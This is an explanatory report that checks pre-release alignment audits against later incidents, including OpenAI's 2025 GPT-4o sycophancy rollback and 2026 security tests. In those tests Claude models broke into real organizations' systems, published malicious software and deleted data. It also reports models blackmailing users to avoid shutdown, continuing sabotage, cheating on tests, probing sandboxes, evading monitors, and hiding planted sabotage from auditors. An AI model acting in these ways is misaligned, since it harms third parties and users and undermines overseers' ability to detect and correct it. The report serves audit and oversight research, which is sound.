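# Checking pre-deployment alignment audits against how models behave after release

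## What does an alignment audit claim before release, and what could show it wrong?

An alignment audit examines, before release, whether an AI model tends to act against the intentions of its developer or users. It differs from a capability evaluation, which measures what the model is able to do. For example, an audit might check whether a model that can break into a server does so when a user has only asked it to fix a program. OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies that build the most advanced ("frontier") models publish audit results when they release a model, and for the first weeks those results are most of the evidence outsiders have.

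After release, more evidence comes from production traffic, meaning the real conversations people have with the model and the real tasks they give it. Some of these go wrong. An incident is a documented case of a model behaving harmfully or against intentions outside a sealed test. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes Claude models that reached the internet during security exercises and gained unauthorized access to the systems of three organizations. These cases count as incidents even though the exercises were tests, because the exercises weren't sealed and the organizations were real. Comparing a record of incidents with the earlier audits is one way to learn how far to trust the next audit.

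### Who audits, and how

AI developers do most alignment auditing themselves and invite others in on agreed terms, whereas an auditor in accounting is normally an outsider. METR, an independent nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the first of Anthropic's company-wide risk assessments. According to *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), METR saw evidence that the public did not, and endorsed the stated level of risk while doubting some of the arguments for it. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, runs its own tests on models that developers give it access to before release. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) examined whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants inside an AI company, and confirmed no instance of it.

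Much of an alignment audit is automated probing. One AI model acts as the investigator. It invents a situation, fakes the output of software tools and talks with the model under test over many turns. A grader then scores the transcript. *ANCHOR* (2026) describes two such systems, an auditing framework called Petri and a set of auditing agents that researchers applied to Claude Opus 4 before its release. The method can be run at large scale. For its *System Card* (2026) on Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of a single model, Anthropic generated tens of thousands of test transcripts, and experts read hundreds of them.

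Scripted scenarios give testers more control but lose some of that breadth. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues placed models in simulated high-stakes jobs and recorded agents covertly changing code and helping users commit fraud. In their earlier experiments, models had blackmailed a user to avoid being shut down. In each of the 297 scenarios in UK AISI's suite, the model acts as a research agent at an AI company and has to finish a task alone. In a variant, testers give the model a work history in which another model has already begun sabotage, then check whether it continues the sabotage or reports it.

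Hands-on testing covers situations that nobody thought to script. Employees use the new model for their daily work while monitors search the logs, and specialists try to make it misbehave or to defeat its safeguards. Auditors also read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, for intentions that the answer conceals. This reasoning gives only a partial view of those intentions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to put incriminating information in its chain of thought.

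Developers report audit results in two kinds of document. A system card is published with a model and describes the developer's tests and their results. A risk report is published periodically and argues that the developer's models pose a particular overall level of risk. Bowman and colleagues chose the name "risk report" over the more familiar "safety case" because they were describing the existing level of risk, not arguing that Anthropic had met a level set in advance. Developers can revise either document after publication. OpenAI published the Astra card on September 3, 2026, and six days later expanded its alignment section to say that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. Anyone checking a developer's claims against later events therefore needs to note which version they are using.

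### Five kinds of audit claim

An audit claim is a statement in an audit that the model's later behavior could support or contradict. Most claims in audit documents from 2025 and 2026 take one of five forms, and later behavior is much more likely to contradict some forms than others.

Perhaps the most familiar audit claim is "We found no sign of X". In its February 2026 *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic wrote that its assessment "found no evidence of dangerous coherent misaligned goals", meaning harmful aims that a model pursues consistently across many situations. Read literally, this describes the result of a search, so falsifying it would require showing that the auditors had such evidence and missed it or left it out. Most readers, though, will conclude that the model has no such goals, and later behavior can contradict that conclusion.

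The literal claim can be true even when the larger one is false. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on Claude Mythos Preview describes an exercise in which researchers trained a model to slip bugs into code, but only after it had worked through several sessions that shared one external memory file. Their alignment audit missed the sabotage, though Anthropic's separate monitoring of models in use detected it. Had this been a real release, the statement "we found no sign of sabotage" would have been true in the model's system card, even though the model sabotaged code.

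Rare misbehavior can have the same effect without any special trigger. Suppose a model misbehaves once in 100,000 conversations and auditors run 10,000 independent tests that resemble real use. The chance that they see no misbehavior is (1 − 0.00001)^10,000, or about 90%. Their report of seeing none would be correct, yet ten million conversations after release would contain about a hundred cases. UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* reports that testers found no spontaneous sabotage in any model, but adds that this does not show how the models would act in real conditions.

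Some audits claim that a behavior occurs at a certain rate in the auditor's tests. When UK AISI gave models a half-finished act of sabotage, Mythos Preview actively continued it 7% of the time, compared with 3% for Opus 4.6 and 4% for Sonnet 4.6. Repeating the same test and getting a clearly different rate would count against such a claim. A different rate in production would count against it only if the auditor had offered the figure as an estimate of ordinary use, which auditors often don't do. OpenAI, for example, built one of its main test sets for Astra from conversations that earlier models had handled badly, and warns that error rates on it are not representative of average production traffic. Other figures come closer to real use, such as Anthropic's finding that Fable 5.1 worked around safety classifiers in fewer than 0.01% of the responses Anthropic monitored inside the company.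 A single incident would be weak evidence against that figure, since a million responses could include nearly a hundred such cases and still be consistent with it. To contradict it, someone would need to count the cases in a known volume of similar work and find a higher rate.

Developers also compare a model with its predecessor, for example to claim that it shows less of some misaligned behavior. OpenAI ran Astra through a simulation built from more than 54,000 internal coding tasks and reported roughly half as many flags for higher-severity misaligned behavior as for the preceding model, GPT-5.6 Sol. A comparison can also favor the older model, as when the GPT-5.6 system card reported a greater tendency than in GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended, though at low absolute rates. It would count against a claim of improvement if the same detector, used on similar work, showed the newer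 model doing no better.

A rise in incidents would not be enough to show an audit wrong, because people give a more capable model harder jobs and more freedom. Anthropic made this point about Mythos Preview, which it described as both its best-aligned model and probably the one with the greatest alignment risk. It compared the model to a seasoned mountain guide, whose clients may face more danger than a novice guide's because the seasoned guide takes them on harder climbs.

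"Overall risk is very low" is the hardest claim to test against events. In October 2025, Bowman and colleagues concluded that there was a "very low, but not completely negligible" risk of a model, acting on its own and against its developer's intentions, contributing substantially to a later catastrophe. Such a catastrophe would be strong evidence against their conclusion, but a year without one is only weak evidence for it, because that would be the most likely outcome even if the risk were several times higher than stated. Lesser incidents can test the premises of a risk report, such as "the model cannot carry out complex sabotage undetected". Showing that a premise is false weakens the report's conclusion without refuting it. Anthropic treated incidents this way in September 2026, when it raised its risk rating from "very low" to "low", citing its increased uncertainty after the cybersecurity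 disclosures.

The remaining form, "our tests would have caught X", deserves more attention than it gets, because how much a "no sign" result should reassure us depends on it. Suppose that before the audit we think there is a 10% chance that a model has some serious flaw, and that the audit never raises a false alarm. If the audit catches such flaws nine times in ten, a clean result lowers the chance to about 1%. If it catches them one time in five, a clean result lowers the chance only to about 8%, though the audit report would say "no sign" in both cases.

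Developers can test this claim before release by planting flaws and seeing whether the auditors find them. In its February report on Opus 4.6, Anthropic concluded from several such exercises that its methods "catch at least the large majority of concerning behaviors studied". In one exercise, automated agents working without human help identified the planted quirk in seven cases out of ten. One of the misses was a form of deliberate underperformance on research that is easy to mistake for lack of skill. The model with the memory file came two months later, and was the first that Anthropic's auditors had missed outright in a major exercise of this kind. That miss makes it unsafe to extend the February conclusion to new behaviors, though it does not strictly contradict it, because the conclusion covers only the behaviors studied up to then, in weaker models.

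If someone else finds a failure after release that the audit should have covered, that is evidence against the audit's claim. Anthropic acknowledged something similar in the Fable 5.1 card, writing that external evaluators, not its own internal evaluations, had caught the recent incidents. An audit's claim to detect misbehavior may also depend on when the model chooses to misbehave. UK AISI warned in November 2025 that a sophisticated model might attempt sabotage only when confident of success, and that AISI's tests might not catch this.

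### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's judgment, correct or not, that it is being tested. It threatens all five kinds of claim, because a model that behaves better when it judges that it is being tested will look better in the audit than in production traffic. UK AISI found that every model it examined could reliably distinguish AISI's test scenarios from real deployment data when asked. This doesn't show that the models make the distinction unprompted, or that making it changes their behavior. To address evaluation awareness, Anthropic relies mainly on records of real work by its own staff, where there is no test to recognize. It also suppresses the internal signals that accompany evaluation awareness and reruns the tests. With Mythos Preview, this modestly increased some kinds of misbehavior, particularly cooperation with misuse, and had limited effect on others, such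 as deception. Outside evaluators have fewer such tools. According to the news site Transformer, Apollo Research, an independent evaluator with early access to GPT-6 Astra, concluded that low rates of misbehavior in its tests had little value as evidence either way because of the model's awareness of testing.

### What evidence arrives after release

Usage measurements come closest to a direct check. The developer runs automated detectors over production traffic and counts what they flag. OpenAI, for instance, monitors all external use of Astra in which the model operates tools. No other source offers counts with a known denominator. But the counts miss whatever the detectors fail to recognize, and outsiders can seldom check them. For example, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system for monitoring its own employees' model use and found a strategy that it almost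 never detected. In ordinary operation, the system flagged two occasions on which Mythos Preview inadvertently deleted large numbers of computing jobs, but a later filtering stage kept both from the human reviewers.

Users complain to developers through thumbs-down buttons, emails and social media posts. These complaints cover a wide range of situations that auditors would be unlikely to think of. But users report only what they notice and dislike. A subtle bug may surface months later with no visible link to the model, and users can enjoy flattery even when it misleads them. Flattery led OpenAI to withdraw an update to its GPT-4o model in 2025. Complaint counts also don't account for how many people use the model, so a surge may be due to a growing user base or a viral post rather than a worse model.

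Developers' incident reports contain far more detail because the company holds the transcripts, but they exist only if the company looks for incidents and decides to publish what it finds. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), the earliest of the three break-ins dated from April, and Anthropic found them only after an OpenAI disclosure in July prompted it to review more than 141,000 test runs. Contracts can further limit what a developer reports. In the Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic mentions two more observations by outside partners that it could not describe without those partners' approval.

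Outside investigators don't share the developer's interest in the result, but they may not have access to the product that the public uses. When UK AISI reported that models had acted out of scope during its own cybersecurity tests, it stressed that the configurations it tested were not commercially available, according to IT Brief UK. Investigators who start from public behavior see the whole product but cannot easily tell which part of it failed. In July 2025, for example, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, made frequent antisemitic comments. GovAI's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* traces them to an unauthorized change in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a company places ahead of each conversation. A pre-release audit could at most have tested how the model responds to bad instructions of that kind.

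## What did the GPT-4o rollback show about the checks before it?

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days after completing the rollout. The updated model was sycophantic: it flattered users and agreed with them even when that misled or endangered them. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes what the company had checked beforehand, what the checks found and why it released the model anyway. Few developers' accounts of a failure are this detailed about the decision, but this one is OpenAI's account of its own mistake and contains almost no numbers.

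### From rollout to rollback

OpenAI started the rollout on Thursday, April 24, and finished it on Friday. Staff watched early usage and user feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday they could see that the model was not behaving as expected. Late that night they changed the system prompt to limit the damage quickly. On Monday they began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable. OpenAI published its first explanation late on April 29, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025), and a fuller one on May 2.

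Much of what users reported was merely irritating, such as being told how brilliant they were, but some of it was worse. Axios' *AI sycophancy* (2025) describes Reddit posts in which ChatGPT cheered on people who said they had stopped taking their medication, with replies such as "I am so proud of you." Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* reports that it also reassured users who said they had harmed animals. OpenAI itself says that, beyond flattery, the model validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions.

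Screenshots like these show what the model could do, but not how often it did it. At least some came from people deliberately probing the model. VentureBeat's *Ex-OpenAI CEO and power users sound alarm over AI sycophancy* (2025) quotes an example prompt about stopping medication from an account known for criticizing AI. OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, so even a very rare response would have produced many screenshots. OpenAI could have used its traffic to calculate how often the withdrawn version and the one before it gave such responses, but neither of its two explanations includes a rate. The best evidence that the change was widespread is that OpenAI, which could see the traffic, called the model "noticeably more sycophantic" and withdrew it.

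### What each check found

OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, covered mathematics, coding, chat quality, personality and general usefulness. The results generally looked good, including those on behavior. OpenAI later judged that these tests were not broad or deep enough to catch sycophancy, so the good results were little evidence of whether the model was sycophantic.

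Poor results on a separate group of safety evaluations could block a launch. These evaluations mostly covered malicious users seeking harmful help, which is a different problem from a model too eager to please ordinary users. They also covered high-stakes questions, including ones about suicide and health, and these were probably the closest OpenAI had to a test for the medication replies. OpenAI hasn't said how the update scored. It also had some tests for deception and hallucination, but used them more to track progress than to block releases.

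OpenAI then ran a small A/B test, in which some users got the new model while others kept the old one. It compared the two on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. Users who tried the new model seemed to like it.

The only warning came from the experts who talk with each new model before launch, in sessions OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks". Some said the model's behavior felt slightly off. Nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy in particular, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. These sessions are meant to catch problems that the automated tests and A/B tests miss. They did so this time, but the experts' comments were too vague for anyone to identify the problem.

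No evaluation in the release process tracked sycophancy, although the risk was known. OpenAI staff had discussed it in connection with GPT-4o for some time, and the company's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, explicitly discourages it. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article on the rollback from the education company DeepLearning.AI, cites a 2022 Anthropic study which found that training on human feedback does not remove sycophancy and may encourage it. OpenAI was researching related problems, such as models that mirror a user's mood, but had not yet turned that research into release tests. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* says that OpenAI did not test for sycophancy at all and released the update prematurely.

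### Why OpenAI launched anyway

Before the launch, the update did well in OpenAI's offline evaluations and A/B test, but a few experts were uneasy about it. OpenAI decided that their unease alone did not justify holding the update back and went ahead, citing the positive response from users. A week later it called this the wrong decision. The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in a commentary with the same title as OpenAI's account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, thought the biggest mistake was following the automated evaluations and A/B tests instead of the vibe checks.

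The testers' remark that the update felt slightly off is easier to recognize as a warning in hindsight. If testers said this about nearly every update, which wouldn't be surprising when their job is to notice changes, the remark carried little information, and a rule of stopping whenever a tester felt uneasy would have stopped most releases. If they rarely said it and were usually right when they did, OpenAI ignored its best evidence. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT between the model's launch in May 2024 and this episode. It has not said what testers thought of each one, so outsiders can't tell which case is closer to the truth.

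OpenAI's explanation of the cause also helps in judging how informative the A/B test was. After a model's initial training, OpenAI has it write responses, scores them with several reward signals and adjusts the model to produce more responses like those that score well. The April update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes the ratings probably made the sycophancy worse, because users sometimes favor agreeable answers. Each change had looked beneficial when staff tested it individually.

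OpenAI called this explanation an early assessment, and it has not published an experiment that removes the changes one at a time. The same update also included fresher data and changes to memory, which lets ChatGPT draw on a user's past conversations. OpenAI had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly. In an April 28 post that VentureBeat quotes, Aidan McLaughlin, who designs models at OpenAI, blamed a system message used at launch. Both explanations could be partly right. If the system message contributed, testers needed to try the model with the exact instructions it would have in users' conversations.

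If the thumbs ratings helped cause GPT-4o's sycophancy, the A/B test was much weaker evidence than it looked. This is an inference, since OpenAI says only that its A/B tests lacked the right signals to show sycophancy in enough detail. Training had rewarded the model for the kind of responses that get a thumbs-up, and the A/B test then counted thumbs-up, so OpenAI was in effect treating a second use of the same measure as confirmation. A model that had learned to flatter would do well on that count, and so would one that had learned to be more useful. If both would pass nine times in ten, a pass gives no evidence about which of the two OpenAI had trained.

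The test had some value. It showed that people also liked the new model in live use, and it measured side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, which OpenAI does not list among its training rewards. But those measures also reflect what people like in the moment. Someone who enjoys hearing that a bad plan is brilliant may prefer that answer, come back the next day and not learn that the plan was bad until much later. In its first statement, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

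### What the incident tests

OpenAI had made hardly any audit claim about the GPT-4o update that later events could contradict. It expected the update to be fairly subtle, so it did not announce it proactively, and it did not explain enough of the changes in its release notes. It had not publicly stated that sycophancy was low, or no higher than before. The closest thing to a claim was its decision to launch, which implied that the update would be better for users, and it reversed that decision within days.

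The incident exposed a gap in test coverage and a mistake in weighing evidence. The gap is fairly simple to fix by building a sycophancy test and running it before each release. The mistake in weighing evidence is harder to fix, because adding a test does not tell anyone what to do when the tests look good and experienced people are uneasy. To decide that, OpenAI would need to know how often each source of evidence had been right before.

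A log of predictions would start to provide that knowledge. The team could have written down these three predictions in the week of the launch. OpenAI published no probabilities, so the numbers given with them are all invented.

- *Reviewers who don't know which model wrote which answer will more often call the new model's answer the more flattering one.* To settle this, the team draws 500 recent user messages at random and has both models answer each. Three reviewers then judge every pair, and the majority decides. The prediction comes true if the new model is the more flattering one in over 60% of the pairs where the reviewers see a difference. A tester who felt that something was off might have given this 70%.
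- *In the first week after rollout, the share of sycophantic responses will be at most 1.25 times the old model's share.* An automated grader, fixed before launch, labels 20,000 random responses from the last week of the old model and 20,000 from the first week of the new one. If OpenAI withdraws the update early, the sample comes from the days when it was live. Someone impressed by the offline results might have given this 85%.
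- *OpenAI will not withdraw the update, or change the system prompt to correct its behavior, within 14 days.* Public announcements settle this one. Anyone who supported the launch would presumably have gone above 90%.

The third prediction failed on the Sunday, two days after the rollout was complete. It is the only one outsiders can check, but it partly measures how OpenAI responds to bad publicity. The second measures the behavior more directly, but only OpenAI has the data. Writing it down would have been useful even before anyone knew the outcome, because it requires a grader for sycophancy, and the team would have noticed that the release process had none. The first could have changed the release decision, because it turns a feeling into a question that a few reviewers could have answered in a day or two, while there was still time to hold the update back.

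### What OpenAI promised and later measured

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its release process and to treat problems such as deception and personality as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence was qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. It also said it would give more weight to hands-on testing, let some users volunteer to try models early, and explain the known limitations of even small updates. Outsiders can check some of these promises. OpenAI has since published system cards for updates to ChatGPT's default model, including one in August 2026, whereas the April 2025 update had only release notes with little detail. The promise about blocking launches is harder to verify because the public may never learn of a launch that OpenAI stops internally.

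Three months later, OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gave the first published sycophancy scores, along with measurements from live traffic. The offline test used fixed messages that resembled real use and could draw out a bad response, and lower scores were better. The latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, and the fast GPT-5 model that replaced it scored 0.052, about 64% lower. A slower GPT-5 model that reasons before answering scored 0.040. In early A/B tests, sycophancy was less common with the fast model than with GPT-4o, by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users.

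The offline test got the direction of the change right and came fairly close on its size. This is encouraging, but it is one comparison, and OpenAI published both results together instead of first recording the offline one as a forecast. The live figures are preliminary, and OpenAI gives no sample sizes, margins of error or absolute rates. The two scales may also differ, because the offline number is a score on deliberately difficult messages, while the live number measures how common sycophancy was in a random sample of responses.

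GPT-5 may also have a milder version of April's problem. OpenAI used a sycophancy score as a reward when training it. OpenAI does not specify whether a similar grader produced the offline and live figures. If one did, both would miss any flattery the grader fails to recognize, and they would agree anyway. The commentary *GPT-5s Are Alive* raises the related concern that training against sycophancy people can see will eventually teach models to hide it better, though it accepts that less blatant flattery is a large improvement for now. Still, a sycophancy score is a much better target than a count of thumbs-up. Human reviewers who had no part in building the grader could check whether the improvement is real.

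The GPT-5 card doesn't show whether the new test would have caught the April update. Its baseline is the latest GPT-4o, and it gives no score for the version that OpenAI withdrew. Running the test on that version would be the obvious way to find out.

OpenAI did something similar for two related problems. In August 2025 it acknowledged that it was still working on reliable measures of emotional dependence on ChatGPT. By October it had built tests for that and for conversations with users who show signs of delusion or mania, and it ran them on the August version of its default model, which it had released without either test. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that 51% of that model's responses were acceptable on emotional reliance and 27% on mental health, compared with 98% and 93% after an October update. Like the Astra test set, though, these tests came from cases that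 existing models handled poorly, so the gap overstates how bad the August model was in ordinary use.

OpenAI's published results have since covered these neighboring behaviors instead of sycophancy. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) and *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) contain no sycophancy score, and neither does the safety section of the *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026). The August 2026 card for the GPT-5.6 models in ChatGPT lists no section on sycophancy. OpenAI may still run the test internally, but these cards provide no second data point to follow up the GPT-5 comparison.

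In one clear improvement, OpenAI directly counted undesired responses on sensitive subjects in its A/B tests for GPT-5.1, instead of relying on whether users liked the model. This makes it possible to compare offline and live results for several related behaviors, each time against the preceding model.

| Behavior | New model | Offline test | Early live test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | GPT-5 (fast model) | 64% lower | 69% lower (free users), 75% lower (paying users) |
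| Mental health | GPT-5.1 Instant | Slightly worse | Slightly better, low confidence |
| Mental health | GPT-5.1 Thinking | Better | Slightly better, low confidence |
| Emotional reliance | GPT-5.1 Instant | Slightly worse | Worse, low confidence |
| Emotional reliance | GPT-5.1 Thinking | Slightly worse | Better, high confidence |
| Self-harm | GPT-5.3 Instant | Worse | No increase seen |
| Self-harm | GPT-5.6 Sol (August 2026) | Worse | No increase seen |

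Offline and live tests often disagree, and both can still be right. The offline conversations are close to a worst case. Many are very long and already contain bad responses from earlier models, so a model could get worse at handling them and still do better in typical use. In March 2026 OpenAI said it would investigate the disparities between its offline and live results. It repeated the promise in almost the same words in May, and again in its August card.

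The live tests may also be too small to detect a change. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, OpenAI researchers Williams, Sheahan and colleagues measured unsafe responses about self-harm at roughly four to six per 100,000 turns across four GPT-5-series models. If an A/B test covered 100,000 turns with each model, a doubling of the rate would mean about ten cases instead of five, a difference that chance could easily produce. Finding no increase is therefore weak reassurance about behavior this rare. Larger samples after release can detect such changes more reliably, and Williams and colleagues used about 700,000 conversations to check their forecasts for GPT-5.4. They tracked 20 behaviors, but not sycophancy. The closest was emotional reliance, which they forecast at 10.6 cases per 100,000 turns and then measured at 32.1.

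## What did the agent incidents of 2026 show about earlier audits?

The agent incidents of 2026 can be compared more closely with earlier audit claims than the GPT-4o rollback could. Four Claude models attacked real computer systems during security tests, and Anthropic has published system cards for three of those models.

### The four incidents

All four happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake in the test environment, supplied by the outside evaluation firm Irregular, had left a connection open. Anthropic didn't tell the models which systems they were allowed to attack.

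Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 9, 2026) is the fullest account. It covers seven runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. In the run that worries Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public registry. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. In four runs of a single exercise, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name nearly matched the fictional target's. In the most aggressive of these runs, it downloaded user data and deleted an account.

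The other two cases began when the intended target stopped responding. An internal research model searched the open internet for its target and broke into an unrelated organization's systems, then stopped when it recognized the name of a real company. A version of Claude Opus 4.6 saved partway through training broke into a third party's machine in January 2026. It tried to abandon the task eight times, but a fault in Anthropic's test software prevented it.

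The models ran without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its products, such as classifiers that block cyberattacks, though Anthropic says they had their normal safety training. The incidents therefore test claims about how the models tend to behave, but are much weaker evidence about the products customers use. Anthropic later tried its product classifiers on the three incidents it had studied in depth and found that the classifiers would have blocked all three.

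### How Anthropic's account changed

We need to know what happened in an incident before we can count it as evidence against an audit, and Anthropic changed its account of the 2026 incidents within six weeks. On July 30 it judged them "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", a harness being the software that runs a test. Anthropic argued that the models were wrong about their surroundings because it had given them false information. A month later, its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) added two alignment problems to the operational ones. By September Anthropic was calling them biased reasoning, which is reading evidence selectively to justify carrying on, and recklessness, a willingness to risk harm in order to finish a task.

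The July account relied heavily on the models' chain of thought, and Anthropic now says it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs from that evidence. During the incident, Mythos 5 kept writing that everything around it was a simulation. Researchers later showed tool results from the incident, one at a time, to fresh copies of the model, which judged 79% of them to be signs of a real system. Mythos 5 had clearly concluded that the system was real at only about 1% of its actions during the incident.

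The researchers also reran the incident from just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan, adding clearer signs that the internet was real. The share of reruns in which the model acknowledged that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. But it took actions outside its permitted environment in about 45% of reruns, with or without those signs. Telling the model unambiguously that the system was live stopped it from publishing the software by the original route, though in 22% of those reruns it looked for a simulated way to publish it.

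Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognized that the company was real but wrongly assumed it had permission to attack. When researchers added a notice that access was not permitted, the share of reruns in which it accessed the real site fell from about 69% to 23%, and nearly all of the remaining activity was reading pages or data. A direct prohibition from the operator reduced the share to zero.

The internal research model had been the encouraging case in July because it was the newest of the three models and had stopped on its own. When Anthropic replayed the moment when it stopped, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of reruns. If each further ten actions carried an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, it would have stopped within a hundred actions about 43% of the time, but if the chances were strongly correlated, it might have continued indefinitely. In either case, one good outcome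 was poor evidence for the tentative suggestion in July that more advanced models respond better.

These experiments have weaknesses. The reruns start from transcripts that already contain a good deal of misbehavior, and AI models simulate some of the surroundings and grade most of the results. But in August, UK AISI reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the live internet in separate tests where the institute had deliberately given it access. The open connection cannot explain those actions, which makes the September reading more plausible than the July one, at least for Mythos 5.

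The number of known incidents changed too. Anthropic's July search covered 141,006 evaluation runs but missed a set that also had internet access. Staff found these runs, which included the January case, in August while assembling transcripts for METR. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a first filter selected and found the same four incidents and no others as severe. In October, Anthropic disclosed a further group of less serious cases, according to The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве*, a Russian-language report that cites Bloomberg. In one, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent police a false tip about a murder. In another, Claude agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department.

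Someone counting incidents would thus have known of three at the end of July, four in September and more in October, though the first four had all happened by July. The delay matters because auditors sometimes treat a lack of incidents as evidence of low risk. In March 2026, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, and said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without major incidents. METR was referring to the released model, while the January run involved an earlier version in a test. Still, by March the record of an attack on a real third party had gone unnoticed for more than a month.

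### What the system cards had claimed

In its June 2026 system card for Mythos 5, Anthropic described the model's alignment as roughly comparable to that of Opus 4.8, slightly behind Mythos Preview and ahead of Anthropic's other earlier models. It rated the overall alignment risk "very low", but also warned that Mythos 5 occasionally took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals, somewhat more often than Opus 4.8 did. In some of the card's examples, which closely resemble the later incident, the model interpreted users' permissions too generously and probed the boundaries of its sandbox, the isolated environment it was supposed to work in, when the task didn't require it. In some cases, the model's internal activity indicated that it recognized these actions as transgressions.

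A careful reader of the card could have predicted the kind of misconduct that followed, but not how severe it would be. In one of the card's examples, an agent treated another agent's instruction as permission to edit a running job, although a human had told both to leave the job alone. In the incident, Mythos 5 took almost 1,900 actions, many of them against outside parties, and explained away the signs that those parties were real. Anthropic describes this as a more severe form of known problems, not a new kind of misalignment.

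The pattern for Opus 4.7 is similar. Anthropic's card called it "largely well-aligned and trustworthy, though not fully ideal in its behavior", according to a summary by the technology site All Things How. When testers gave Opus 4.7 coding tasks that had no honest solution, it tried to cheat 45% of the time, the same rate as Opus 4.6. An instruction not to cheat reduced this to 12.5%. Both results fit the incident quite well, since the model turned to a real company only after some 1,800 actions had failed to produce the flag, and it held back in reruns when it was clearly told that access was forbidden. But cheating on a software test is so different from attacking a stranger's database that we can infer little about the rate of one from the rate of the other. *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a commentary, quotes the overall verdict, which was again that alignment risk was very low, though higher than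 for models before Mythos Preview.

Few sentences in the cards turned out to be false. For example, Anthropic had reported that Mythos 5 got around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the responses Anthropic monitored internally. The first three incidents accounted for six of the 141,006 runs in the July search, or about 0.004%. These rates are hard to compare, because a single run can contain thousands of responses and most of the runs probably gave the model no reason to go outside the exercise. A rate like this also gives a trivial workaround the same weight as a break-in.

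The card also said that automated monitoring had surfaced no overtly malicious actions. That may well have been true, but Anthropic acknowledged in August that its monitoring work had missed evaluations, especially those in third-party environments, where it generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Full coverage might not have helped much. When Anthropic later ran its offline monitor on the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because it treated the model's claim that it was in a simulation as true.

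The incidents clearly disproved the unstated claim that the audit would have caught a problem this serious. Anthropic says its pre-release auditing "did not warn us" of misalignment this severe. Its tests had never included a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within the permitted scope. Anthropic is now adding such exercises, along with runs that last for thousands of turns.

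The training records may also have contained a warning. For the June card, Anthropic reviewed several hundred thousand training transcripts and found little sign of deceptive or highly surprising actions. After the incidents, it searched specifically for cases in which the model excused reckless, dishonest or destructive behavior on the grounds that its surroundings were simulated, and found them in about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes. At that rate, a representative sample of 300,000 episodes would contain about 75 such cases. If the June review drew on a similar mix of tasks, the auditors probably had dozens of them in their sample and didn't recognize their importance. In these episodes, unlike the incident, the surroundings really were simulated, which would have made the behavior easier to dismiss.

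The January run is a simpler case of evidence that Anthropic had but did not use. When Anthropic called Opus 4.6 "a well-aligned model" in February, it already had the transcript of that run. The run involved an early version, so it doesn't contradict a statement about the finished model. But it suggests that alignment auditors should read the transcripts of capability tests too, because a model can misbehave in a test meant to measure something else. The timing was awkward again with the Claude Opus 5 card, which is dated July 24, the day Anthropic identified the first three incidents. The card repeats the "very low" risk assessment for Fable 5, the public configuration of Mythos 5. Anthropic later raised its overall rating to "low".

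### The choice between two versions of Mythos 5

Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5 before deciding which to release. Training for the first included early versions of a few "alignment environments", practice tasks that teach a model to respect boundaries. In one kind, a legitimate obstacle makes the task impossible, and the model earns a reward only if it accepts failure. Anthropic left these environments out of the second version's training and also penalized that version for asking unnecessary clarifying questions.

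The second version did slightly worse on the alignment evaluations. Its scores were still close to those of Mythos Preview, and the decline was within the variation Anthropic had seen between training runs. Employees found the second version much more usable. There was also weak evidence that the alignment environments made the model lazier. Anthropic released the second version.

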